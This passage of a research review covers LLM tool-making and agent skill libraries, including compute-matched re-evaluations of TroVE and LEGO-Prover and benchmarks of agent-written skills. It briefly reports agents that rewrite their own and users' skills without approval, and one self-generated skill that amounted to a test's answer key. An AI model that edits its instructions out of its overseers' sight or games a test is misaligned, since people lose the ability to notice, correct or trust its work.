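The rising scores suggested that models were learning useful libraries. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (*Library Learning Doesn't*, 2024) checked this by counting how often the stored functions appeared in later solutions. They excluded each function's first use, so a function that appeared in two solutions counted as reused once.

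A rerun of TroVE on the MATH problems with CodeLlama-7B got roughly the published accuracy. The final toolboxes for the seven subjects held a combined 15 functions written by the model, with none for algebra, geometry, intermediate algebra or precalculus. The published counts of TroVE's tools are higher because they include import statements, such as `from sympy import solve`, which load existing software. Only two of the 15 functions appeared in another correct solution, for a total of three reuses across 3,201 questions. The function that checks whether a number is a perfect square was reused once, and the one that checks whether a number is prime was reused twice.

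LEGO-Prover tries to turn proofs in ordinary English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. It stores the lemmas (small proven results) it produces so that it can use them on later problems. It produced more than 20,000 lemmas, and about 6 per cent of them appeared in the prompts for the final, successful proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions.

A count of exact copies might miss a lemma that the model adapted, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also ran the systems with reuse disabled. In TroVE, they switched off import mode and kept the number of attempts at 15. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, for instance from 25.8 to 29.0 per cent in number theory. In LEGO-Prover, they gave each problem its own library, and the system solved one fewer problem. This test used only 12 problems and two runs.

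Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, repeated the LEGO-Prover study with newer models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, and found no lemma that appeared word for word in two successful proofs. This time, they also looked for adapted copies by measuring how much of a lemma's text would have to change to match part of a solution. The lemmas that the search had supplied resembled parts of single solutions more closely than other lemmas in the library did, but they were no more likely to resemble parts of two different solutions. The model was using its lemmas, but each one tended to be useful for only one problem.

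These counts weaken LATM's cost argument. If a function is used only once, the whole cost of making it falls on one question, and the saving in the formula does not occur.

### Giving the baseline the same computation

*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) traced TroVE's better scores to its number of attempts rather than to reuse of its functions. TroVE writes 15 programs for each question and takes a vote. Its published score on MATH was 20 per cent, compared with 12 for the baseline. When Sesterhenn and colleagues ran both themselves, TroVE scored 22, while the baseline scored 14 with one program per question and 24 with 15. They concluded that the original comparison had given the baseline far fewer attempts.

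Sesterhenn and colleagues also found a mistake in the released code that had lowered TroVE's score. The published description has all 15 answers voting together, but the code held a vote within each of the three modes and then a second vote among the three winners. Suppose the right answer is 7. Import mode gives 7 twice and 3 three times, create mode gives 7 twice and 4 three times, and skip mode gives 7 three times and two other wrong answers. The code's second vote is then a three-way tie between 3, 4 and 7. If all 15 answers vote together, 7 wins with seven votes. Correcting the mistake raised TroVE to 25 per cent, one point above the baseline, a difference they do not consider significant. TroVE also took 148 hours to run, against 84 for the baseline.

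For 44 per cent of the problems, at least one of TroVE's 15 programs gave the right answer, compared with 43 per cent for the baseline. In both systems, voting then failed to select the right answer for many of those problems, which lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. A better way of choosing among the answers would help far more than the toolbox did.

LEGO-Prover also lost most of its advantage when it was given the same amount of computation as a simpler method. *LLM Library Learning Fails* compares it with a method that turns the English proof directly into a formal one. With GPT-4o and 50 attempts each, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3 per cent of a sample of problems, and the simpler method solved 23.1 per cent. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation, because other processes were writing and revising lemmas at the same time. With equal budgets, LEGO-Prover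 solved 23.8 per cent. With o3-mini, it used 14 times as much computation per attempt as the simpler method. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved fewer problems than the simpler method even before adjusting for computation.

These re-evaluations cover a narrow range of cases. Sesterhenn and colleagues used only CodeLlama-7B, as the original study did, and their checks on other datasets were preliminary. The tests with GPT-4o and o3-mini used between 5 and 20 per cent of the proof problems because of the cost. MATH may also offer little to reuse. After reading the dataset, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively concluded that its questions are too varied and that standard Python packages already cover the steps they share. For example, `sympy` already has a function that tests for primes.

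A higher score isn't enough to show that a library works. The DynaSaur system did very well on a benchmark for general assistants while rarely reusing its own functions, and extra computation would also explain that result.

### Agents that learn their way around a website

Web tasks offer more to reuse than competition maths problems. A shop's search page works the same way for every customer, and a model is unlikely to have learned its layout in training. Web tasks therefore seem a fairer test of whether stored skills help. Researchers often use WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of sites such as an online shop, a forum and a code-hosting service.

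In 2024, Wang, Mao and colleagues introduced Agent Workflow Memory, which stores skills as text. After each attempt, a model judges whether the agent succeeded. If it did, the system extracts routines from its recorded actions and replaces specific details with placeholders, so that "search for a blue kettle" becomes a procedure for finding any product. The system adds the routines to the prompt for later tasks, and the agent can build on them. For example, a routine for finding a place on a map becomes the first part of a routine for getting its postcode. The method raised the success rate on WebArena from 23.5 to 35.5 per cent and brought a relative gain of 24.6 per cent on Mind2Web, a benchmark made from recorded tasks on real websites. The system doesn't test the routines before the agent uses them, so it can store a bad routine if the model mistakes a failure for a success.

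Agent Skill Induction stores skills as programs rather than text. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) have the agent turn the steps of a successful attempt into functions. The agent then repeats the task using the new functions, and the system keeps them only if they work. On WebArena, this agent succeeded on 40.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 36.3 per cent for text routines and 32.7 per cent for the same agent with no skills. It also needed 10.7 to 15.3 per cent fewer steps. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain over text routines mainly to testing the functions before keeping them.

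SkillWeaver (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) has the agent practise on a new website before doing tasks there. The agent proposes skills that might be useful, tries them out, and turns the ones that work into functions. The success rate rose by 31.8 per cent on WebArena and by 39.8 per cent on live websites. Both are relative gains, so if the starting rate is low, a few extra successes can produce a large percentage.

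SkillWeaver also gives the best evidence in this group that strong agents can pass skills to weaker ones. Functions written by a strong agent raised a weaker agent's success rate on WebArena by up to 54.3 per cent in relative terms. LATM showed something similar for puzzles in 2023. The receiving agent has more to do on a website, because it must recognise which page it is on and decide whether a stored function fits, and a bad choice can change something on the site.

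These gains may come from extra computation, and nobody has settled this question for web agents as thoroughly as Sesterhenn and colleagues did for TroVE. Success rates and steps per task leave out the model calls used to judge attempts, write skills, test them and practise. A fair comparison would let the agent without skills use the same amount of computation on extra attempts. *LLM Library Learning Fails*, from April 2025, identified no other study of libraries written by language models that controlled for computation.

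Extra attempts are harder to use on a website than in a maths test. TroVE can write 15 programs and take a vote because the wrong ones do no harm, but an agent ordering a kettle can't place 15 orders and then vote. Unlike a real shop, a benchmark's copy can be reset after every attempt. Saved skills may therefore be worth more on real websites than the maths results suggest, even if the savings in steps are modest. Sesterhenn and colleagues were themselves optimistic about web skills, and cited SkillWeaver and Agent Skill Induction.

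### Tool making in 2025 and 2026

LATM's main claim has held up within its limits. When many requests need the same procedure, a strong model can write it once and a cheaper model can use it repeatedly. *LLM Library Learning Fails* argues that current systems don't save money this way when they have to discover for themselves what is worth storing, but LATM's experiments avoided that problem by grouping the questions first. CREATOR's finding that related questions benefit from a correct shared tool also stands, provided the questions are already grouped. TroVE's claim that its toolbox makes answers more accurate did not hold up when re-evaluated on MATH. The re-evaluations didn't test its finding that people can check such solutions faster, which rests on six people.

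Other researchers' descriptions of the field have been slow to reflect the re-evaluations. The survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025) still presents LATM's tool cache as a way to cut costs while maintaining performance, and does not mention how often the stored tools are reused.

The 2025 LEGO-Prover study suggested leaving the search for shared steps to conventional software that is known to do it well. It also suggested training models to make good tools, because prompting alone didn't seem to be enough. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) takes the second approach with SMITH, a system that uses reinforcement learning to train one model both to write tools and to call them. For each test problem, the model writes a Python function and a formal description of its inputs, calls the function, and uses the result to write its answer. This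 takes about three model calls.

Like CREATOR in 2023, SMITH makes a new tool for every problem. Only the skill of making tools persists, in the model's weights. If a model can write a good function in one call, a library of simple functions is less useful, because finding the right one and checking that it fits also take effort. A stored procedure is more valuable when it contains something the model couldn't easily work out again, such as how one company's website behaves or which date format a supplier uses.

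## How do packaged agent skills work, and how do agents write them?

Anthropic designed its packaged skills to hold this kind of local knowledge. Its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee.

Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. OpenAI had already adopted skills by then, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms*. Google's *Developer's Guide to Building ADK Agents with Skills* (Nigam and Saboo, 2026) reported that more than 40 products could read the same skill files by April 2026.

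### What the folder contains

Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder that contains at least a file named SKILL.md. A packaged version of the invoice skill might look like this:

```
supplier-invoices/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── convert_invoices.py
└── references/
    └── account-codes.md
```

The SKILL.md file opens with a short header and continues with instructions in ordinary text:

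```
---
name: supplier-invoices
description: Converts the supplier's monthly invoice file into
  accounting entries. Use when importing supplier invoices.
---
1. Check that the dates have the day first.
2. Run scripts/convert_invoices.py on the file.
3. If the script reports an unknown account, read
   references/account-codes.md.
4. Compare the sum of the entries with the total on the last line.
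```

The header needs a name of up to 64 characters, which must match the folder name, and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The description should cover both what the skill does and when to use it, because the agent uses it to choose between skills. The specification's example of a poor description is "Helps with PDFs." Optional fields cover the licence, the software the skill needs, tools the agent may use without asking (an experimental feature), and any other labels the author adds.

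Under the four-part definition of a skill by Jiang and colleagues, the description serves as the applicability condition and the instructions are the policy. The format has no field for the termination condition, but some products cover it by convention. For example, the template in *Skills System*, Nous Research's manual for the open-source agent Hermes, has a "Verification" section on how to confirm that the procedure worked.

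In his blog post *Agent Skills*, Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". The specification puts no restrictions on a skill's instructions, and its validator checks only the header and the naming rules, so a folder with wrong instructions can still pass.

### Loading in three levels

Anthropic illustrates the loading process with a skill for PDF files. When the agent starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. If the user wants to fill in a PDF form and Claude picks the PDF skill, it runs a command that reads the full SKILL.md into its context. That file points to another, `forms.md`, which Claude only needs to read for tasks that involve forms. The folder also holds a Python script that lists the fields in a form, and Claude can run it without reading the script or the PDF into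 its context.

Anthropic calls this progressive disclosure. The first level is the skill's name and description, the second is the body of SKILL.md, and the third is everything else in the folder. According to the specification, the first level takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word), and the second should take fewer than 5,000.

Nigam and Saboo calculate how many tokens staged loading saves for an agent with ten skills. If a developer pastes all ten sets of instructions into the system prompt, they take up 10,000 tokens. With staged loading, the agent starts with only the ten names and descriptions, which total about 1,000 tokens, or 90 per cent less.

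The saving shrinks as the agent opens more skills. With one skill open, the total is 2,000 tokens, 80 per cent less than the long prompt. With nine open, it is 10,000, the same as the long prompt. The saving is larger when skills are longer. If each of the ten skills were 5,000 tokens, putting them all in one prompt would take 50,000 tokens, compared with 6,000 for the ten descriptions and one open skill.

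The model also processes its context again at every call. Suppose a job takes 20 model calls, and the agent opens one 1,000-token skill after the first call. The skill text then totals 1,000 + 19 × 2,000 = 39,000 tokens, compared with 200,000 for the long prompt. The conversation and the user's files take up the same space either way, so the total token count falls by a smaller percentage.

Even with staged loading, a large library takes up context, because the list of descriptions grows with every skill. At 100 tokens each, the descriptions of 500 skills would use 50,000 tokens before the agent started work. Some products therefore ask for much shorter descriptions than the specification allows. Nous Research sets its own limit of 60 characters, which leaves little room to explain when a skill applies.

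Bundled scripts also run only if the harness allows them. In Cloudflare's *Agent Skills*, a version for agents on that company's servers, a developer has to turn on script execution. Unless the developer grants more access, the scripts have read-only access to the agent's files and no network access. They stop after 30 seconds by default.

### Asking an agent for a skill

The simplest way to get an agent to write a package is to ask. Anthropic advises users to have Claude record successful approaches and its common mistakes as they work on a task together. Hermes has a `/learn` command for this, which also accepts sources such as a folder of documentation, a web page or a book. For a book, the agent writes a short SKILL.md with the main ideas and an index, plus a reference file for each chapter or topic.

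A second method is to give the agent a skill about writing skills, often called a skill-creator. The version that Nigam and Saboo print has six rules, mostly about length and naming, and two reference files: the specification and an example of a finished skill. When a user asks for a skill that reviews Python code for security problems, the agent opens the skill-creator, reads both files and writes a new SKILL.md. The file gives instructions on input validation, authentication and cryptography, and sets a format for reporting problems by severity.

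This security skill came from a request and the model's general knowledge, whereas the January invoice script came from an import that worked after failing twice. The same model could presumably do much of the security review without the file. A skill-creator helps an agent write a file in the right format, but it doesn't supply experience to put in it.

Nigam and Saboo use the skill-creator inside Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, so that an agent can write skills while it is serving users. They call this a "skill factory" and describe it as a way for an agent to extend its abilities without human intervention. But in their sample instructions, the agent outputs the file's text for the user to save, so a later episode can find the skill only after a person or other software saves it. They also recommend that a person review each generated skill and that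 developers test it before use.

### Reviews that run in the background

In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic hoped that agents would create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. By late 2026, two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, were creating and editing skills by default, without being asked.

OpenClaw is an agent that people use through messaging apps, a command line or a browser control panel. According to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, the agent may save a procedure during a conversation after a difficult task with several steps, or correct a stored skill that has just misled it. A separate background run also reviews the conversation after every ten model iterations, counted across all the user's messages in a session, and saves anything worth keeping. An iteration seems to be one pass through the agent's loop, so a single long request could trigger a review.

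Nobody has to approve the change. The software checks the file's format and size and scans it for security problems. If it finds a critical security problem, such as a password in the text, it rejects the change. Otherwise the skill takes effect immediately. The software keeps the previous version so the user can undo the change. A user who wants to approve changes first can switch background reviews to a mode that saves drafts, which no session loads until the user accepts them.

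The new skill belongs to the agent that wrote it. That agent can use it from its next turn, in the same session or a new one. An operator can restrict which other skills the agent sees, but can hide a skill the agent wrote only by archiving it. The software archives a skill if nobody uses it for 30 days.

Immediate writes are a recent change. OpenClaw presented the feature in June 2026 in *Skill Workshop*, a blog post with the same title as the current manual. At that point, every new skill began as an inactive proposal. The post's reasoning was that a user can ignore one bad answer, whereas a bad skill can affect all later work of that kind. Unprompted proposals were also off by default at the time. As late as September, OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works* listed a user applying a proposal as the only way to change a live skill.

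The June argument still applies, because undoing a change helps only if somebody notices it. OpenClaw reports background changes in its control panel, but messages about them in other channels are off by default. Someone who uses the agent only through a messaging app may therefore never learn that it has rewritten its own instructions.

Hermes works in a similar way. Its system prompt asks the agent to save a skill after it works out a multi-step procedure, gets past errors, or is corrected by the user. A background copy of the agent also reviews the work about every ten agent turns, according to Nous Research's *Curator*. The model decides whether to save a skill. Use Apify's *Hermes Learning Loop* (2026), a vendor's guide, found no confidence score or similarity threshold in the documentation.

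By default, nobody approves a skill in Hermes either. A user can turn on a setting that holds every change until the user accepts or rejects it. Once a skill is in the Hermes skills folder, new sessions that use that folder list it automatically. A user can also redirect new skills to a folder that several agents share, so that one agent's skill is available in the others' sessions.

Hermes's background review can also rewrite skills that the agent didn't create, including handwritten skills and ones the user downloaded. Nous Research explains that a lesson should go into the skill that governs the task, whoever wrote it. Hermes normally logs each change, so a user can see what changed and reverse it.

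Other products require a person to approve a draft skill before it enters the library. Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, has an experimental feature, off by default, that reads records of past sessions when a new session starts. According to Gemini CLI's *Auto Memory*, the feature considers only sessions that have been idle for at least three hours and contain at least ten user messages. It puts draft skills in an inbox, and only those the user promotes become available, starting with the next session.

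Warp, a company that sells software for programmers, has agents propose changes to skills the way programmers propose changes to code. In the example in Warp's *How to build a cloud software factory*, one agent reviews code and people comment on its reviews, with one comment praising it for suggesting a timeout on web requests. A second agent, called the "outer loop", turns those comments into an edit to the code-review skill and submits it for approval. In *Setting up a Skill-based improvement loop*, Lloyd adds that an automated grader could replace the human feedback when the goal is clear enough.

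### Cleaning up

An agent that saves a skill after every hard task soon has many that overlap. Nous Research warns that without maintenance, a Hermes library fills up with dozens of narrow near-duplicates. Hermes therefore has a second background process, the curator, which runs about once a week when the agent has been idle for at least two hours. Its documented default is to archive agent-written skills after 30 days without use, although another passage on the same page gives 90 days. It does not archive skills that the user has pinned or that a scheduled job needs. The curator can also merge overlapping skills, but this is off by default because it uses 50 to 100 model calls per run and changes many files.

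OpenClaw has a daily process that shortens one overlong skill at a time. The model moves sections that only some tasks need into reference files, which shifts them from the second level of loading to the third. The software requires the main file to shrink by at least 20 per cent. A separate model call then compares the old and new versions rule by rule. If this check still finds a lost or weakened rule after one repair attempt, the software keeps the old version.

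Unlike Voyager, both products have a procedure for retiring skills, but 30 days without use is a crude test of a skill's value. An agent could need a skill for annual accounts only once a year, and either product would normally archive it eleven months before its next use. The user could restore the skill, but only if someone remembered that it existed.

### How packages differ from Voyager's functions

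Voyager saved a program only after GPT-4, prompted separately, judged that the program had completed its task. OpenClaw and Hermes check new skills mainly for format, size and dangerous content, and neither manual describes a trial run before a skill becomes available. The agent usually writes a skill after doing the work in a conversation, which is some evidence that the method is sound. But the written summary might leave out a step, and a format check wouldn't catch that.

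Voyager's functions ran the same code on every call, whereas a SKILL.md file is mostly prose, which the model interprets anew at each use. If the supplier adds a second total line to its invoice file, an agent following written instructions may see that it should drop both, but a script that drops only the last line would import the other total as an invoice. Written instructions also make behaviour less predictable, so Anthropic's solution is to put steps that need exact results into scripts, as in the PDF example.

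Voyager's software also chose which skills to show the model, by comparing descriptions and returning the five closest matches. With packaged skills, the model reads every description and decides which skill to open. It can open none if none fits, but it can also overlook a useful skill because its description is vague.

Packaged skills are also easier to move. Voyager's functions worked in a different agent, AutoGPT, but only with the same Minecraft control functions. A SKILL.md folder is ordinary text and code, so a user can copy it to another computer, publish it or load it into another company's product. The skill may not work there if it refers to a tool that the new product lacks or carries labels that only one product understands. Hermes, for example, uses its own labels to hide a skill when certain tools are missing, and another product may ignore them. Copying a folder also copies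 any harmful instructions in it, so Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and inspecting others before use.

### How many public skills exist, and who wrote them?

Users can download skill packages that other people have shared in public collections. In May 2026, Nous Research's *Skills Hub* listed 691 skills from four registries. Of these, 89 came with Hermes, 81 were official extras, and 521 came from the community. By October, the project's documentation covered eight kinds of source, including two collections with about 480 scientific skills in total and a catalogue of more than 200 skills that each explain how to use one website. These sources may overlap, so adding their counts wouldn't give a reliable total. The counts also leave out skills.sh and ClawHub, two public directories that Hermes can search but for which Nous Research gives no figures.

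Nobody knows what share of the public skills were written by agents. The specification has no field for whether the author is a human or an agent. Authors can add a name as an optional label, but the name may not show which they are. For example, Nous Research's *Authoring Hermes-Agent Skills (in-repo)*, a skill that teaches the agent to write skills, lists its author as "Hermes Agent", which could mean either the program or the project.

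Private libraries have the same problem, even when the software keeps records. A sample status report from Nous Research covers a library of 155 skills, with 43 marked as agent-created, 78 marked as saved during conversations with the user, and 34 with no information about the author. An agent may therefore have written 121 of them, or 78 per cent. But the label "agent-created" records whether the clean-up process may archive a skill, so a handwritten skill gets the same label when a user hands it over to that process. Some of the files probably have more than one author, because the background review also edits handwritten skills.

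## Do agents do better with libraries they wrote themselves?

OpenClaw and Hermes save skills by default, which makes sense only if those skills help in later episodes. In 2026, several research groups tested whether they do by comparing agents with and without skills on the same tasks. Good skills helped a great deal, but agents rarely wrote good ones on the first attempt. Skills that agents wrote without testing helped little on average and sometimes hurt performance. The best automatically written skills came from a system that tried out each skill and rewrote it several times.

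### What a good skill is worth

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, measured the value of curated skills, which people wrote or selected. The current version of the benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and software engineering, each with an automatic pass/fail test. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times without skills and three times with the curated ones.

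The average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Because an agent that already passes many tasks has less room to improve, Li and colleagues also calculate a normalised gain:

g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p₀ is the pass rate without skills and p₁ the pass rate with them. GLM 5.1, a model from Z.ai, went from 32.7 to 58.4 per cent, so its normalised gain g is 25.7/67.3, which means the skills closed about 38 per cent of the gap between its score without them and a perfect one. The average normalised gain was 25.5 per cent.

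In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9 per cent of the time. With a curated skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and the functions to call, they passed 68.5 per cent of the time. Across the benchmark, curated skills raised the pass rate by 28.8 percentage points in natural science, but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that models already learn much of what they need for the last two fields during training.

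Skills helped less when they were longer or more numerous. Scores rose by 18 to 19 points on tasks with one to three skills, by 10.1 points on tasks with four or more, and by 0.7 points on the five tasks with the longest instructions. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills than without them, for example when a skill prescribed a heavy optimisation method and a simple one would have passed.

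These figures come from favourable conditions. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter of their own quality rating. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 out of 12 on that rating, compared with 6.2 for public skills. Someone who installs public skills at random would therefore probably gain less than 16.6 points.

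### Skills written before the first attempt

Li and colleagues also had three command-line agents write their own skills: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. For each task, one agent received the instructions and Anthropic's skill-creator, and was told to write skills for the task but not solve it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only the new skills. The table gives the pass rates in per cent.

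| Agent and model | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Agents with self-generated skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below agents with no skills. An earlier version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, reported an average effect close to zero.

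To find out what went wrong, Li and colleagues read the records of 12 runs, chosen because the scores differed sharply between conditions. The most common of the three causes they found was that the agent never opened the skills. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent didn't list, read or mention them.

Another cause was that writing the skill interfered with the task. In the Claude Code runs, the writer and the solver shared one trial. In a task to convert a 3D model, the writer produced a correct file but put it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The trial ended while the writer was still working on the skill.

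The third cause was wrong content. For a task about a 3D scan, an agent wrote in its own skill that the coordinates were in millimetres, then submitted a mass off by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill includes a warning against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, which weakens the example.

The clearest success for a self-generated skill was suspect because the skill amounted to an answer key for one task, repairing a web page. The writer could see the environment in which the solver would work, and its skill named the faulty components and every page element that the test would check.

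The three causes don't fully explain the drop. A skill that the agent never opens should not change the pass rate, yet the pass rates of Codex and Gemini CLI both fell by more than 11 points. The audit covered only 12 hand-picked runs, so it may have missed other causes.

The experiment also has a narrow scope. The agent writes the skill without having done the task, and the skill is used only for that task. The experiment shows that asking an agent for a skill in advance is a poor way to prepare for a job, but it doesn't test whether a saved method helps on later tasks.

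Skills written from source material gave similarly weak results. *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillGenBench, which has 187 tasks whose procedures are scattered through code repositories or long documents. In one part of the benchmark, the method has to write its library before it receives any task, much as an agent does when it saves skills for later. Zhou and colleagues combined five skill-writing methods with six models. A single model, MiniMax-2.5, then used all the skills, so differences in the scores came from the skills and not the agent using them.

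With no skills and up to three tries per task, MiniMax-2.5 passed 13.8 per cent of the repository tasks and 23.4 per cent of the document tasks. Only one of the five methods, SkillSeekers, beat those scores on average, by 0.6 and 1.6 points. Some pairings of model and method did better, such as GPT-5 with EvoSkill, which reached 31.2 per cent on the document tasks.

The low scores don't mean skills were useless for these tasks. While building the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues generated a reference skill for each task, revised it using test results, and reworked or replaced tasks that an agent still couldn't pass with it. The five methods in the comparison had no access to the tests.

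### Skills written after an attempt

An agent that has just done a job knows where the difficulties were, so it should be able to write a better skill. *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly on 100 tasks containing 502 sub-problems, with similar sub-problems within each task. In one condition, an agent writes skills before attempting the task. In another, it attempts the task without skills, receives a summary of the run and its grades, and then writes skills for a fresh run of the same task. The second condition is an easy test for a skill, since the task hasn't changed and the writer has seen its own grades.

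Peng and colleagues ran five models in two harnesses, OpenClaw and nanobot. Without skills, all five scored below 20 per cent in OpenClaw and between 56 and 96 per cent in nanobot. Something in the OpenClaw set-up probably lowered every model's scores, so the nanobot scores are more informative.

| Model | No skills | Skills written before | Skills written after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
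| MiniMax-M2.7 | 91.0 | 92.9 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.7 | 87.4 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.5 | 59.9 | 54.3 |

Peng and colleagues attribute most of the losses to the quality and fit of the skills. That can't explain DeepSeek's score of 1.0, because DeepSeek created no skills in that condition. It also can't explain the two large drops in OpenClaw, where GPT-5.4 fell from 18.6 to 1.1 per cent and DeepSeek from 20.0 to zero, because neither model created any skills there. Some other part of the procedure presumably failed. In the remaining seven cases, writing skills after an attempt changed the score by between −2.1 and +3.5 points. Each task ran once per condition, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

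Token use was more consistent. For the three models with published figures, attempting the task, writing the skills and attempting the task again used between 3.3 and 3.8 times as many tokens as doing the task once. Peng and colleagues count all of those tokens against a single reuse. As with LATM's tools, the number of tokens per task would fall if later tasks used the same skill.

*SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did test later tasks. Its benchmark has 166 tasks in 20 families of eight or nine. Tasks in a family follow the same workflow, such as reading several ledgers, removing duplicates, calculating balances and checking them against a total, but with different contents. A stored skill therefore has a real chance of being useful again, unlike most functions in the maths toolboxes of 2023 and 2024.

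An agent starts each family with an empty library and works through the tasks from easy to hard. After each task, it receives the record of its run and a description of what the automatic test found missing or wrong. It then writes a patch, which can add, change or delete skills. If Sₜ is the library after task t and Δₜ is the patch, then

Sₜ = Apply(Δₜ, Sₜ₋₁)

where the model writes Δₜ from the old library, the record and the feedback. At the end of the family, the benchmark empties the library.

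Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models. Six did better with their own skills than without, one stayed the same and four did worse. The average gain was 1.8 points, but the change varied widely between models. The table shows six of the 11 models.

| Model | Pass rate without skills (%) | Pass rate with its own skills (%) | Skills written per family | Tasks that used a skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
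| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7 | 71.1 | 1.05 | 46 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.3 | 34.9 | 2.50 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 55.4 | 2.55 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 2.55 | 53 |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 45.2 | 44.6 | 5.45 | 12 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 52.4 | 46.4 | 1.10 | 85 |

Three of the four losses and one of the six gains are just one task each out of 166. The other five gains are at least four tasks each, and the other loss, by GPT-5.3 Codex, is ten. The gains also depend on detailed feedback after every task, which few users would give and which the agents without skills did not receive.

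Zhao and colleagues concluded from the records that most models can write a skill but differ more in whether they can repair a bad one. Opus 4.6 corrected its spreadsheet skills after specific failures and reused the corrected versions. When other models stored a wrong method, they often repeated the mistake in later tasks.

### The library or the memory?

An agent that learns over a series of tasks may benefit from its library or just from remembering what happened. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *ContinualSkillBench*. They arranged 500 existing tasks into five series of 100, covering healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work. Each series runs roughly from easy to hard, and tasks that could teach something useful for later ones come first. After every task, the agent receives feedback and may write or revise skills.

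Guan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, scoring each task from 0 to 1. They compared working through a series of tasks with starting each task afresh. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field, the agents did better when they worked through a series, and the average score was 0.071 higher, or about 16 per cent.

But these agents kept their earlier conversation as well as their library. Guan and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the agent kept the conversation and the feedback but couldn't write skills. They ran it with GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7 in law, finance and healthcare. Adding a library didn't raise the average score, which was 0.585 for agents with only the conversation and 0.582 for agents with both. Agents that started afresh averaged 0.469.

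On healthcare questions with one exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.321 when it started fresh and 0.857 when it worked through the series, with or without a library.

The averages combine two kinds of task with different results. On questions with one exact answer, agents with a library did better in five of six comparisons and equally well in the sixth. On open-ended tasks, agents without a library did better in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that stored skills help an agent stick to a fixed procedure or format, but may make it rely too heavily on earlier solutions when a task calls for something new.

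This result has limited bearing on agents such as Hermes, which can carry a skill into a new session that has none of the old conversation. Guan and colleagues' agents kept their working context through all 100 tasks, so they were in effect still in their first episode. Guan and colleagues show that a library adds little when an agent still has that context, but they didn't test how well a library can replace lost context.

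Keeping the full history isn't always a good alternative, either. Zhao and colleagues also tested putting the whole record of earlier work in front of each new task instead of a skill library. Opus 4.6 then passed 51.0 per cent of SkillFlow's tasks, compared with 62.7 per cent with no history or skills and 71.1 per cent with its own skills. It is hard to tell why history helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other, because the two use different tasks and Zhao and colleagues report this test for only one model. A long unedited record may distract the model from the task.

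Other ways of storing experience have also had modest results with strong models. *Evo-Harness* (2026) introduces a method for turning experience into skills and compares it with six earlier methods on five benchmarks, all with Claude Opus 4.6. It reports that five of the six earlier methods scored about the same as an agent that learned nothing. One of the five was Agent Workflow Memory, a 2024 method that had helped an earlier agent on WebArena but did not beat the agent without learning on any of these benchmarks. Perhaps a strong model already works out most of what the stored routines contain.

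The new method did better on all five benchmarks. Its largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where the pass rate rose from 62.9 to 73.0 per cent, or nine more tasks. The method's developers ran this test themselves.

### Testing and rewriting a skill

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, reported the strongest result for automatic skills in October 2026. Their system gives the work of improving skills to a second agent, which they call the meta agent. It runs on the same model as the agent that does the tasks, and improves one skill at a time:

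1. It has the task agent attempt the task with the current skill, and reads the record to find out why an attempt failed.
2. It writes one or two changed versions of the skill and explains each change. In a task about exporting parts of a 3D scene, for example, it traced a failed check to one action and added an export script to the skill.
3. It tests the new versions.
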